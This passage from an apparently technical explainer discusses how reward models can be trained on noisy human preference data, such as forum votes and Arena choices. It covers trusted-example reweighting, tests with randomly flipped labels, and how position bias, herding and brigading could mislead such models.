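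For forum data, clean labels could come from people who compare two answers without seeing their scores or positions. Checking 5% of SHP, about 19,000 pairs, would cost between $1,900 and $13,500 at the 10 to 70 cents per label estimated for the annotators of *Skywork-Reward-V2*, though specialised subjects would need more expensive judges. CleanRM would also need to be adapted to preference pairs, which Pan and colleagues leave for future work.

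#### Learning weights from trusted examples

Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, use trusted data without estimating flip rates. They give all training pairs equal weight and train a reward model. They then calculate how slightly increasing each pair's weight would change the model's loss on a small trusted set. They lower the weights of pairs for which the increase would raise this loss, raise the weights of those for which it would reduce the loss, and repeat.

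Their training data consisted of 155,577 choices by users of Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. Without weighting of this data, a model with 500 million parameters had a loss of 0.663 on trusted comparisons in science, mathematics and programming. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693, so the model had learned very little that applied to those comparisons. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557. In another test, they added some of the 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, and weighting undid the damage in almost all cases.

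Arena's votes are real human judgements, but unlike forum votes, each comes from one person choosing between two answers to their own question. Neither answer has had more time to collect votes, and the voter sees no earlier votes. Driss and colleagues therefore tested careless and hostile voting, but not the effects of exposure time or herding.

They also found that, for every budget of trusted pairs they tried, using 250 to set the weights and the rest for ordinary training worked better than using all of them for either purpose. Keeping only the pairs that seemed most useful was riskier, because some selection methods skewed towards longer preferred answers when they kept very few pairs. This could teach a reward model to judge by length.

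Driss and colleagues also learned a rule that calculates each pair's weight from a numerical summary of the text, so a developer doesn't need to learn every weight separately. The rule worked on new pairs and on models with up to 7 billion parameters. For forum data, it could also use the posting times, the number of answers on the page and the vote counts. It might then learn to give less weight to pairs in which an early answer won narrowly, without anyone specifying a threshold. There appears to be no published test of this.

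### What tests with random flips leave out

None of these four training methods has been tested on forum votes by its creators. SHP appears only in the Cleanlab estimate. Meta-reweighting was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, but the labels came from people comparing the summaries, not from Reddit scores. Most of the evidence for noise-tolerant training comes from labels that researchers flipped themselves.

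Reward models tolerate such flips fairly well even without special treatment. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (March 2026) reports a RewardBench score of 0.843 with the original labels, 0.804 with a quarter of them randomised, and 0.757 with half randomised. HelpSteer2's labels have seven levels, three in favour of each answer and one for a tie, so many of the random replacements still favoured the right answer. At most 11% of all labels switched from one answer to the other when a quarter were randomised, and at most 21% when half were.

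The same study reports almost no loss from what it calls "systematic shift noise", even when it affected every label. This noise moved each label up or down one level at random, turning "slightly better" into "better" or a tie, but it never reversed a preference or favoured a particular kind of answer. The result is therefore not evidence that reward models tolerate systematic bias.

A correction designed for random flips can fail when position bias causes the flips. In the earlier example, the better answer won only 42% of the time in the fifth of pairs where it was posted second, and 90% of the time in the others. Correcting for the overall flip rate of 12% lowers the 42% to 39%, which strengthens the wrong preference, and raises the 90% to 103%, which distorts pairs the bias hadn't affected.

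A separate flip rate for the affected pairs would solve this in principle, but it can't be estimated from noisy labels alone. A group in which 60% of the labels favoring the better answer were flipped looks the same as a group in which people really did slightly prefer the other answer. CleanRM's proof excludes such cases because it requires the two flip rates to add up to less than 100%. A brigade that reverses 90 of the 100 labels about a product is well beyond that limit.

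Clean labels can reveal the problem only if they cover the affected pairs. A random 5% sample would include about five of those 100, too few to have much influence on a rule learned from thousands of other pairs. Choosing which pairs to check would work better. Good candidates include pairs from pages with many answers, pairs won by an answer posted much earlier, and pairs from threads linked from a hostile community.

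The usual benchmarks could also miss the damage. If a reward model has learned the wrong preference about one product, or a slight preference for the wording of early answers, its average score over thousands of unrelated questions may barely drop.

A more informative test would start with answers whose quality trusted judges had rated. Researchers could post them in order on a simulated page, let simulated readers vote with realistic position bias and herding, and train reward models on the labels. Comparing these models with others trained on labels with the same number of random flips would show how much the pattern of errors matters. Liu and colleagues simulated votes in this way to test Counterfactual Voting Adjustment, but did not use them to train a reward model.
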